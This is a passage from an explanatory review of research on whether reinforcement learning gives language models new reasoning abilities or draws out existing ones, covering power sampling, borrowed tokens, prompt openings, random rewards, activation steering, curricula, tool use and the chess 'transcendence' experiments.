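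On MATH-500, power sampling recovers about 87% of the GRPO gain for the first model and 86% for the second. It beats GRPO on programming, but the GRPO training used only mathematics problems. Power sampling has its largest lead with Phi-3.5, but that result is the least informative because GRPO made the model worse and the starting model was already instruction-tuned.

Power sampling also kept the responses varied. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, power sampling's pass@k was higher than GRPO's at every k above 1 and matched the base model's at the largest k. This is good evidence that the base model could already solve most of these problems and that ordinary sampling understates what it can do.

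### Harder problems and other baselines

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found much smaller gains from power sampling. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with up to 8,192 tokens per response. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2024 problems, power sampling scored 9.6% and ordinary sampling 10.0%. On the 2025 problems, power sampling scored 13.8% and ordinary sampling 9.6%. Greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token every time, scored 16.7% in 2024 and 13.3% in 2025. Each year has only 30 problems, so these differences amount to a few problems at most, but power sampling scored well below the trained model's 23% on both sets.

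It also produced more failed responses. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. A model usually assigns repeated text a high probability, so a method that favours probable text may also favour loops.

The poor result may be partly due to the sampler. Zhang and colleagues used 16 blocks per response, as Karan and Du had, but allowed longer responses, so each token got fewer revisions. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that a random cut usually falls in the middle of a routine calculation, so the model rewrites details and rarely changes its approach. They instead cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. On the 2026 AIME, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 3.2% with ordinary sampling, 6.4% at low temperature, 9.5% with random cuts and 10.3%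 with their method. Power sampling can therefore help on hard problems too, though the scores remain low.

The two studies also measure the gain from different starting points. Zhou and colleagues' ordinary sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged, while Zhang and colleagues' uses a temperature of 0.6. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH-500:

| Study | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling with random cuts | After reinforcement learning |
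|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 58.5% | 79.5% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |

Power sampling reaches nearly the same score in both. It recovers 19% of the gain from reinforcement learning if the starting score is 76.0%, but would recover about two thirds if the starting score were 58.5%. The second figure is rough because the prompts and length limits may differ.

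A test of what the base model can do in practice should use its best available settings. By that standard, the increase from 58.5% to about 79% comes from abilities the model already had. Power sampling doesn't show where the trained model's remaining ten-point gain comes from.

### Borrowing the trained model's words

Zhang and colleagues then generated text with the base model, using the trained model for only a few tokens. At every step, both models compute their most probable next token from the text so far. If the two tokens match, the program samples the next token from the base model; otherwise, it uses the trained model's token. The two tokens differed about 4% of the time.

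The trained model almost always opened with "Alright", and so did every response written by this method, so the researchers also tested that word alone. In another control, they kept the same opening but used the base model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed.

| Method | What comes from the trained model | pass@1 on 120 AIME problems | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Nothing | 10.0% | 0% |
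| Opening only | The word "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Opening and base model's preferred tokens | "Alright" and the places to stop sampling | 14.7% | 51% |
| Borrowed tokens | "Alright", the places and the tokens | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | Everything | 19.3% | 100% |

Supporters of the elicitation view can argue that the base model must have been able to do almost all the reasoning, because it wrote 96% of the tokens when nearly all the gain was recovered. Supporters of the creation view can answer that the other 4% made the difference. After the same opening, the trained model's tokens added 5.2 percentage points, while the base model's preferred tokens added only 1.5. A few tokens may turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the base model's large share of the text doesn't show that it could have reached the right answer alone.

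In principle, the trained model could also have passed on the answer through the borrowed tokens. On 19 problems, the base model failed all 16 attempts and the combined method succeeded at least once. The successful responses each contained about 240 borrowed tokens that changed the text. Even if each token only settled a choice between two equally plausible words, together they would carry about 240 bits, and an AIME answer takes only about 10 bits to specify.

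There is no sign that the trained model supplied answers in this way. About 75% of the tokens it supplied were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2% were numbers. Some led the base model to check its work instead of concluding. For instance, after the base model had added 404 and 405, the trained model supplied the word "Wait", and the base model then checked for double counting.

Such words help only in the right places. When a fixed rule instead inserted "Wait" after certain formulas, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The base model could continue a check once it had begun, but the rule inserted "Wait" whether or not a check was needed. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use skills it already has. But deciding when to check is part of solving a hard problem, so one can also call it a new ability.

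A disagreement means only that the trained model's token was not the base model's most probable one. The token might have been a close second, with a probability of 40% under the base model, or it might have had a probability of one in a million. If most borrowed tokens were close seconds, elicitation would be the better explanation.

With 256 attempts per problem, the combined method solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Its lead over the trained model suggests that the trained model's choices are useful on some problems that the trained model fails to solve alone, perhaps because its responses have become too similar to one another.

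### Openings that prompt reasoning

A fixed opening is the same for every problem, so it gives the base model no information about any particular one. If it recovers the gain, the base model must already have had the ability. The opening "Alright" is therefore better evidence for the elicitation view than the borrowed tokens are, even though it recovers much less of the gain.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports even better results from openings. For each base model, the researchers listed 20 two-token openings it was likely to write, tried each on 30 training problems, and chose the one for which the model's answers agreed with one another most often. This selection used no correct answers and no trained model.

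For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". It raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised the same score from 72% to 87%, about the same as a trained version. Longer responses don't fully explain the gains, since some other openings made Olmo's responses even longer but less accurate.

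Reinforcement learning makes the same openings more common. In Wang and colleagues' own training runs, the probability of Olmo's opening rose from 14% to 65%, and Qwen's rose from 4% to 58%. When the models from before and after training continued the same text, they differed most over the first two tokens and much less after that. When the researchers fixed the opening from the start of training, reinforcement learning added little.

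This is a much stronger result than the 35% that Zhang and colleagues found on AIME. Their problems were harder, and they trained for longer and on different problems. Models may learn to start a response well early in reinforcement learning, and later choices may matter more on hard problems. Nobody has yet tested this by tracking both effects through a single long training run.

### Where the openings get their effect

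Because Olmo's training data are public, Wang and colleagues could investigate why "Okay" would make a model reason better. In the mid-training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic examples of long reasoning. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training set of 10 billion tokens and trained the model again.

After mid-training on the original data, the model scored 2.4% on MATH-500 when its responses started with "Chicken", and in one case it invented a problem about chicken nuggets. After mid-training on the edited data, it scored 37.2% with the same opening, close to the 38.3% with "Okay". The opening therefore works because the model associates it with a certain kind of text, whatever the word means. "Okay" kept its effect after the edit, probably because it had already helped before mid-training.

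These results support the elicitation view of reinforcement learning, but Olmo's base model had already been trained on long worked reasoning, much of it probably written by other language models. Its ability to reason after "Okay" came from training before reinforcement learning, but not necessarily from ordinary human text.

The method also fails on some models. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B among those they tested. They note that other researchers have reported limited gains from reinforcement learning on Llama models, and larger gains when a Llama model first gets more mathematical training. If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviors that earlier training created, it should help less when those behaviors are missing.

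### Rewards that ignore the answer

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can improve some models even when the rewards are random. With random rewards, correct and incorrect rollouts get the same advantage on average. The rewards therefore contain no information about how to solve problems, so the gain has to come from the model and the training algorithm.

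Wang and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening behaviours that were already common after pre-training. The clipping limit in GRPO may contribute, since it favours common tokens. If a model's most common behaviour is a good one, such as opening in a way that leads to careful reasoning, almost anything that strengthens common behaviours will raise its score.

This would also explain why the effect depends on the model, since random rewards would have nothing to strengthen in a model without a useful common habit. The experiments on openings fit this account but don't test it directly, because they did not use random rewards.

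Training with random rewards can raise a model's benchmark score, so a higher score alone does not prove that the model learned from its rewards. Genuine rewards may still improve the score further. A run with random rewards is best used as a control, and any additional gain from genuine rewards depends on rewarding the right answers.

### Steering a model from the inside

A researcher can change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing and producing text, instead of changing the words. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used this method to separate the ability to do a reasoning step from the ability to select when to do it.

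They first recorded the activations of trained reasoning models and sorted them into 5 to 15 categories per model, for activities such as checking a result or setting an intermediate goal. They found the categories with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each pattern of activations as a combination of a few recurring ones. For each category, they learned a vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that activity when added to its activations.

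Both models then run on the same problem. If they agree on the next token, the program writes it. If they disagree, the program uses the trained model's activations to determine the category and adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The base model then generates the token.

This recovered about 76% of the gain, on average across three sets of mathematics problems, for four models trained by reinforcement learning. It recovered about 11% for four distilled models and about 20% for a model trained with both methods. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. In the 2025 conference version of *Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when*, they tested fewer models, reported recovering up to 91% of the gap, and drew the broader conclusion that post-training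 in general teaches when to use existing abilities.

The vectors add some information from the trained model. The researchers fitted them to make the base model predict the trained model's next token, and the trained model still determines when each one is used. But choosing among 15 vectors provides at most about 4 bits at a time, plus whatever the strength of the push adds, and 15 vectors can't store solutions to hundreds of problems. The 76% recovery is therefore better evidence of existing ability than the 90.5% from borrowed tokens, though weaker evidence than a 76% recovery from a fixed opening would be.

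The low figure for distillation is harder to interpret. It may mean that the distilled models learned new ways to reason, which would fit Yue and colleagues' finding that a distilled model stayed ahead of its base model at every k. It may also mean that a few vectors can't capture the teacher's style. Recovery was near zero for the two smallest distilled models and 15% to 20% for the two largest. Either the larger base models already had more of the teacher's abilities, or the method works better on larger models.

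### What changes inside the model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, tested whether the gain from post-training appears in a model's activations before the model writes anything. They trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from those activations alone. On medium-difficulty, multiple-choice logic puzzles, post-training raised the classifier's accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, while the accuracy of the model's written answers rose by up to 33 points.

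The gain therefore arises mostly while the model is writing. They also found that the content of the written reasoning affected the activations far more than differences between the models' parameters did. This helps explain why a new opening or a few borrowed words can have such large effects, since every word becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used one sparse autoencoder on 13 versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct saved during a training run, so they could track the same activation patterns throughout. About ten patterns accounted for most of the change. The ones that grew stronger mainly involved arithmetic signs, mathematical formatting and the start of new steps.

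When the researchers added these patterns to the starting model, its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. But this score counted an answer only if it was correct and in the required format. The share of responses in that format rose from 9% to 60%, while accuracy under more lenient scoring changed only a little. Most of the recovered gain therefore came from how the model presented its answers, so the result is a weak test of whether a base model can already reason.

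After another 2,000 training steps, accuracy under the lenient count rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues accept this as a modest gain in reasoning, so their results don't support the view that reinforcement learning improves only formatting.

They also took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 samples. On average, it solved them in 23.5% of single attempts, so most were only slightly too hard for it. The result confirms that reinforcement learning makes the model solve such problems more reliably, but it doesn't test what happens on problems that the starting model almost never solves.

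In a last test, the researchers identified a small set of patterns involved in arithmetic reasoning. Removing them from the trained model greatly reduced its accuracy, but adding them to the starting model recovered only a small part of the gain. The small recovery doesn't prove that the starting model lacked the ability, because adding the patterns may be the wrong way to bring it out. The added patterns stay the same at every step, whereas a calculation has to respond to each intermediate result.

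## What changes when information comes from outside the model

Most of the losses at large k came from one kind of training, in which a model works alone and learns only whether each answer was right. The limit might come from reinforcement learning itself or only from this set-up. If it comes only from the set-up, developers could get past it by giving the model more information to learn from.

A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, and much less on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a verdict carries about 0.011 bits on average, so it takes around 90 attempts to get one bit. A worked solution can supply hundreds of useful tokens at once.

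Sources of outside information also differ in when they help. A teacher usually helps only during training, so the trained model has to solve the test problems alone. A tool also helps when the model is in use, so a fair comparison has to give the starting model the same tool as the trained model.

### Teaching a model the problems it never solves

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher only on problems near or beyond the limit of what a model could solve. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds, each with three steps:

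1. The model attempts every training problem 256 times, with three random seeds. The researchers sort the problems by when the first correct answer appears, on average: on the first attempt (Easy), by the 8th (Medium), by the 32nd (Hard), by the 256th (Frontier) or not at all (Beyond).
2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 Frontier and Beyond problems, and the researchers fine-tune the model on them. The prompt asks the teacher to check its work halfway through and to consider an alternative approach.
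3. The model goes through GRPO on a chosen range of difficulty. If too many problems are Beyond, the researchers include easier ones so that enough groups of rollouts contain a success.

Each new round re-sorts the problems because the model has changed. The table compares the results with those of ordinary RLVR, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

| Model | pass@1: start / RLVR / curriculum | pass@256: start / RLVR / curriculum |
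|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.7% / 26.6% / 30.1% | 65.1% / 66.3% / 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% / 8.0% / 26.5% | 53.6% / 48.6% / 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% / 19.8% / 13.7% | 42.4% / 56.6% / 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.1% / 5.2% / 7.4% | 49.0% / 34.0% / 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.2% / 4.5% / 9.8% | 35.0% / 36.9% / 40.8% |

On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points with the curriculum and fell by 0.5 with ordinary RLVR. The five starting models together left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts each. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these and lost 38 that their starting models had solved. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning lost more problems than they gained.

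The study has no comparison with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning can raise pass@256 by itself, so reinforcement learning may have contributed little to the gain. The paper also doesn't name the teacher.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of the AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, but Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, measured 90.0% for a model of the same name. A short token limit or an unsuitable prompt could explain the difference. If so, the model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" problems under better conditions. The pass@1 figures are uncertain too, because the curriculum-training paper gives two values for the trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, 63.9% and 46.1%. Both are well above the starting model's 17.7%.

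### Partial solutions and worked examples

A teacher can also supply the first part of a solution and leave the model to finish it. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model starts near the end of a solution, and the starting point moves earlier as training continues.

The model in the earlier example gets each step of a ten-step problem right 10% of the time, so it solves the whole problem once in 10 billion attempts. If the teacher supplies the first nine steps, the model succeeds 10% of the time, and a group of 16 rollouts has an 81% chance of containing a success. Once the model gets the last step right 90% of the time, the teacher supplies only eight steps, and so on. When the model finally has to write all ten steps, it succeeds about 4% of the time at first, provided that it has learned to get each of the other nine right 90% of the time. The reward still depends only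 on whether the attempt is right or wrong, but the model now succeeds often enough to learn from it.

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) instead puts complete solutions to other problems in the prompt. At the start of training, half of the prompts begin with two solved examples. This share falls steadily to zero, so the model must learn to work without them. For each of five puzzle tasks, the researchers used 20 example problems with reasoning written by GPT-5.2. They also trained a model to program in Q, a language for financial databases that reads from right to left and is rare in public code. The Q examples contained only code.

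| Task and model | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | GRPO | GRPO with fading examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.3% | 8.7% | 53.3% | 75.7% |
| Making 24 from four numbers, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 4.3% | 6.7% | 48.0% | 60.7% |
| Transforming rows of digits, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% | 25.0% |
| Programming in Q, a Qwen model pre-trained on Q | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 26.3% |

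Examples helped the untrained models only slightly, but even a small improvement can matter early in training. If all word-sorting problems were equally hard, a group of eight rollouts would contain at least one success 10% of the time without examples and 52% of the time with them. In Q, ordinary GRPO mostly taught the model to write valid code, which it did 89% of the time, but the model rarely solved the problem. With fading examples, only 81% of the programs were valid, but many more passed all the tests.

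Supporters of the elicitation view can point out that examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so the first successes came from the starting model, which only needed a better prompt. This is a reasonable account of word sorting, but it is less convincing for Q, where the untrained model solved almost nothing even with examples. All of these scores are for single attempts, so we can't tell from them whether the starting model would have matched the trained model if given hundreds of attempts.

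The examples don't always help. When Agashe and colleagues replaced GRPO with RLOO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, the Qwen model improved on three puzzle tasks but got worse on two. Its success rate at manipulating grids of numbers fell from 8.7% to 1.7%.

### Tools and the token budget

Lin and Xu argue that a tool strictly enlarges what a language model can do. Their first example is a problem that can't be solved without the output of a random function. A model can get this output by calling the function as a tool, but without the tool it has to guess. If the output is 256 bits long, a guess succeeds with probability 2^−256, or about 10^−77. Because this probability is still above zero, the tool enlarges accessible support rather than strict support.

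Their second argument is more useful in practice because it applies to calculations that a model could in principle write out in words. They count a strategy as feasible if the model gives nonzero probability to some response that carries it out within a token budget. A program that checks every case is about as long for ten million cases as for a hundred, but a written check grows with the number of cases. So for any budget, there is a problem size at which the program fits and the written check doesn't. A model with a tool can also choose not to use it, so it keeps every strategy it had before.

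One of their examples is a competition problem about polygons with m sides of one length and n sides of another. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, for which such a polygon can fit in a certain circle. The model turned the geometry into an equation, then wrote a short program to test all 10,000 pairs. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, a model working only in words would have about 1.6 tokens to test each pair.

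The proof applies to strategies rather than problems. A mathematician might rule out most of the pairs with an inequality, without checking them one by one. The proof also requires only a nonzero probability, so even a model with random parameters would qualify if it could run Python. The enlargement happens as soon as someone connects the tool, so the proof doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds.

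Lin and Xu's experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of having Python either. They compared Qwen3-8B without tools against a version trained by reinforcement learning to use Python. On 512 hard olympiad problems, pass@256 was 68.4% for the original model and 82.0% for the trained one, and the pass@k curves never crossed. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the trained model and 1.8% only by the original. The trained model also led by about 9 points on problems that depend mostly on abstract insight, where it often used short programs to test a guess before trying to prove it. Measuring how much of the gain came from training would require giving the original model Python too.

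### Agents with the same tools before and after training

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, made this fairer comparison with a search tool. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions. Before and after training, they gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The most interesting test questions require two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first identify the director.

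On 100 such questions, the starting model solved 77 and the trained model 81. The trained model solved five that the starting model didn't, and missed one that it did. With a single attempt, the trained model did slightly worse, at 33.5% against 36.3%, but it did better than the starting model as the number of attempts grew. Zhai and colleagues call this an expansion of the model's abilities, because usually the trained model is ahead with one attempt and the starting model overtakes it with more.

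The evidence is weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. The starting model would also fail all 64 attempts about half the time on a question that it solves in 1% of attempts. Zhai and colleagues themselves describe the mechanism as reweighting strategies that the starting model already had.

The comparison with supervised training is more informative. Fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same 200 questions reduced the number solved to 73. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved. In 64 attempts at a question, the fine-tuned model tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning. Training on outside solutions can therefore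 also narrow the range of approaches a model tries, especially if the solutions follow a similar pattern.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found larger gains in environments that respond after every action. The table gives pass@8 for Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO.

| Environment | A quarter of the turns, before → after | All turns, before → after |
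|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with holes (70 turns) | 30.3% → 28.7% | 61.6% → 72.4% |
| Programming (10 turns) | 34.0% → 29.2% | 48.3% → 59.0% |
| Calling software functions (24 turns) | 3.0% → 2.5% | 26.4% → 30.2% |
| Querying a database (10 turns) | 23.1% → 23.1% | 33.5% → 46.0% |

With all turns available, the trained model did better than the original model in every environment, and it kept its lead as the number of attempts grew. With a quarter of the turns, it did not do better in any environment. When researchers put both models in the same situations, the trained model chose the better action in only 47% of programming situations and 43% of grid situations. Right after an error that the researchers had inserted, it did so in 67% and 66%. Training had mostly taught the model to recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns.

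Recovery depends on the environment, because the model has to see that something went wrong. Recovery also suggests how ordinary actions can add up to a new ability. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the trained model's individual actions were plausible under the starting model, but that the starting model gave the trained model's complete successful sequences far less probability than the trained model did. This doesn't prove that the starting model couldn't succeed, since it might do so through other sequences. The trained model's lead, which persists with repeated sampling, is stronger evidence of a new ability, though it could still reverse with thousands of attempts.

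The poor results with few turns appear to come from how the model was trained. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns during training, the model outperformed its starting model with a quarter of the turns, solving 38.1% of the programming tasks. With all the turns, it solved 61.2%.

### Search with a formal verifier

A formal verifier, such as the proof assistant Lean, checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules. Lin and Xu note that such tools cut off wrong branches at once, so the model doesn't waste tokens on them. The verifier also rules out lucky answers, because every step of a proof that passes is valid.

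But a valid step may not help complete the proof. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and at each one, 10% of the model's proposals are valid and useful, 30% are valid but useless, and 60% are invalid. Without a verifier, the model completes the proof once in 10 billion attempts. With a verifier that rejects invalid steps, a quarter of the remaining proposals are useful, and the model succeeds about once in a million attempts. The success rate is nearly 10,000 times higher, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

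To slow that growth, the search also needs a way to judge which unfinished proofs look promising. A model can learn this from earlier searches, and training on the proofs it finds can lead it to propose useful steps more often. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, combines search and reinforcement learning with Lean in this way.

### The comparison with AlphaZero

AlphaProof builds on AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero began with random parameters and the rules of chess, Go or shogi, and learned to beat the strongest existing programs without training on any human games. Its random starting version would not have played that well in any realistic number of games. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce abilities that the starting model did not have in practice.

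Before each move, AlphaZero searched through possible continuations, guided by a network that estimated which moves were good and who was winning. Training made the network imitate the moves the search preferred and predict the winner more accurately. The better network then made the next search stronger.

This worked partly because a random player tries every legal move often enough. Chess has 20 possible first moves and Go has 361, so each one soon appears. A language model relies on pre-training to make sensible continuations likely, but this can also make a necessary, unusual step extremely rare. If such a step had a probability of one in a million, it would appear only about five times in the 5.3 million rollouts of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, even if every rollout reached the point where it was needed. So a language model tries familiar steps often enough, but not all the steps a new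 solution might require.

Self-play also gave AlphaZero an opponent of matching strength at every stage. Even two random Go players produce a winner, so the program could learn from its first games. Its opponent improved as it did, so the results stayed informative. Cai and colleagues show that a group of rollouts is most likely to contain both successes and failures when the success rate is 50%. At that rate, a group of 16 has a more than 99.99% chance of containing both.

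Mathematics problems don't adjust in this way. A hard theorem doesn't get easier for a weak model, which may fail every time and learn nothing. Sorting the problems again after each round, as in Cai and colleagues' curriculum, partly makes up for this, but only if the collection contains enough problems of suitable difficulty. A model could also write its own problems, but solving some of them may not prepare it for those it can't yet solve.

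The game results AlphaZero learned from were also exact and easy to compute, because the rules determine who has won. Formal proofs can be checked just as exactly and easily, and programs with thorough tests come close. Most writing can't be checked this way, since no program can reliably assess whether an essay's argument is good.

### Where did the teacher's ability come from?

A supporter of the elicitation view can object that learning from a teacher leaves open where the teacher's own ability came from. If a teacher's solutions enable a student to solve new problems, the teacher could already solve those problems or similar ones. The teacher might have gained that ability through reinforcement learning or had it since pre-training.

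If the elicitation view is a claim about all post-training, successful teaching contradicts it, wherever the teacher's ability came from. A student who learns calculus has gained an ability even though the teacher already had it. But if the claim is only that reinforcement learning can't create abilities, the objection is a good one, and teaching is weak evidence against the claim.

The objection is weaker when feedback comes from tools or environments. When running Python code shows that a guess fails for n = 17, or a game shows that a move was a mistake, the model gets information that need not have come from a stronger model. Any new ability it develops from this feedback can't simply be copied from a teacher.

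A model can also get help from an earlier version of itself. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that trains a base model by reinforcement learning, then starts again from the same base model. In one of every 16 rollouts, the first trained model replaces tokens to which it assigns a much lower probability than the new model does. This help stops after 60 training steps. The paper reports better results than ordinary reinforcement learning, without using a stronger teacher. This shows that useful guidance can come from the model's own earlier training, though higher accuracy alone doesn't rule out that the base model could have found the same solutions.

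## Whether a model trained on human text can exceed its authors

AlphaZero surpassed human players without learning from any of their games. A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, so human ability might limit what the model can do. Whether it does is a separate question from whether post-training adds new abilities.

### What sceptics think is missing

Three researchers have argued that learning from text is not enough, but they disagree about what else a system needs. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that a system needs an internal model of how the world behaves, so it can predict the results of possible actions and plan ahead. He thinks making text predictors larger will not provide this.

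François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. By this definition, a high score on a familiar kind of task may only reflect a lot of practice. In December 2024, Chollet accepted that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. So he objected mainly to models that apply stored patterns, not to every model that starts from text.

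In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that human data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. They therefore expect further progress to come mainly from systems that learn from the results of their own actions.

Their premise is true, but it doesn't rule out a model working out a discovery from what the text does contain, for example by connecting two published results. The argument is also about learning by imitation. Reasoning models learn from rewards as well, so a discovery by one would not prove Sutton wrong.

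### Why prediction can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as 8,051 followed by 83 and 97. The person who made the list could easily do so by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model reading from left to right sees 8,051 first, so it can reliably predict the next number only by factoring. Similarly, a chemist can report the result of an experiment by reading an instrument, but a model has to know some chemistry to predict it.

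This shows that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model has matched the author, though training may not achieve that improvement. If the primes had several hundred digits, no known method could factor the products in practice, and the model would learn only to write plausible-looking numbers.

### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the question its first formal treatment. They describe k experts, each of whom responds to an input x according to a probability distribution f_i(y|x). A reward measures the quality of each response, and R(f) is the average reward. A model trained to imitate the experts achieves transcendence if

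R(model) > the largest of R(f_1), …, R(f_k)

It therefore has to beat the best expert, not just the average one.

They first prove that a perfect imitator cannot outperform the best expert it learns from. If the training data come equally from all the experts, the imitator learns the average of their distributions, so its reward is the average of their rewards. For example, if three players find the best move 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, a model that imitates them perfectly finds it 50% of the time.

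This result doesn't contradict the argument about primes, because under the definition, an expert's score depends on what they write, not on what they could do if asked. The person who made the list always writes the correct factors after each product, so they get a perfect score for factoring even if they can't factor. A model that learned to factor would only match that score, even though it could factor numbers that the person couldn't.

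Lowering the sampling temperature makes it possible for a model to outperform the people it imitates. Suppose chess players in a given position choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly also plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, it plays that move about 98% of the time, because a lower temperature favors the most common choice and the players' mistakes are spread across six moves. The effect is like a majority vote among the players.

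The vote fails when more players make the same mistake than find the best move, and power sampling has the same weakness. For example, if 50% of players choose a tempting but bad capture and 40% find the best move, lowering the temperature to 0.25 reduces the model's chance of playing the best move from 40% to about 29%.

The experts can be good at different things. Suppose each of ten players always finds the best of 20 moves in a different tenth of all positions and plays at random in the rest. Each player finds the best move 14.5% of the time overall, and so does a perfect imitator of the group. In every position, the imitator gives the best move a probability of 14.5% and each other move 4.5%, so always choosing the most probable move would find the best move every time. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can surpass a single teacher whose mistakes are random.

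### The chess models

To test the theory, they trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the chess website Lichess, limiting each model to games between players below a certain rating. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves, without being given a board or the rules. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper's text also gives about 1450 for the first. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed the players it was trained on, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

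Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In common positions, players in the higher-rated dataset chose less varied moves, so there was less disagreement to average out. But they could measure this only in positions that occurred many times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. All three models were also the same size and played without seeing the board. If such a network can't play much above a 1500 rating whatever its training data, that limit would explain the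 results equally well.

Lowering the temperature doesn't train the model, so the two weaker models surpassed their teachers without gaining any ability they lacked after pre-training. Zhang and colleagues say that their results are "just denoising of errors" and are not evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not.

### Combining what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the theory in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* to cases where averaging isn't enough. They generated text from simulated experts about invented people and places, then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on it. The facts were fictional, so the model could not have learned them in pre-training.

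In the first experiment, the experts made independent errors. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. About 20 experts gave the right answer to any given question, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert.

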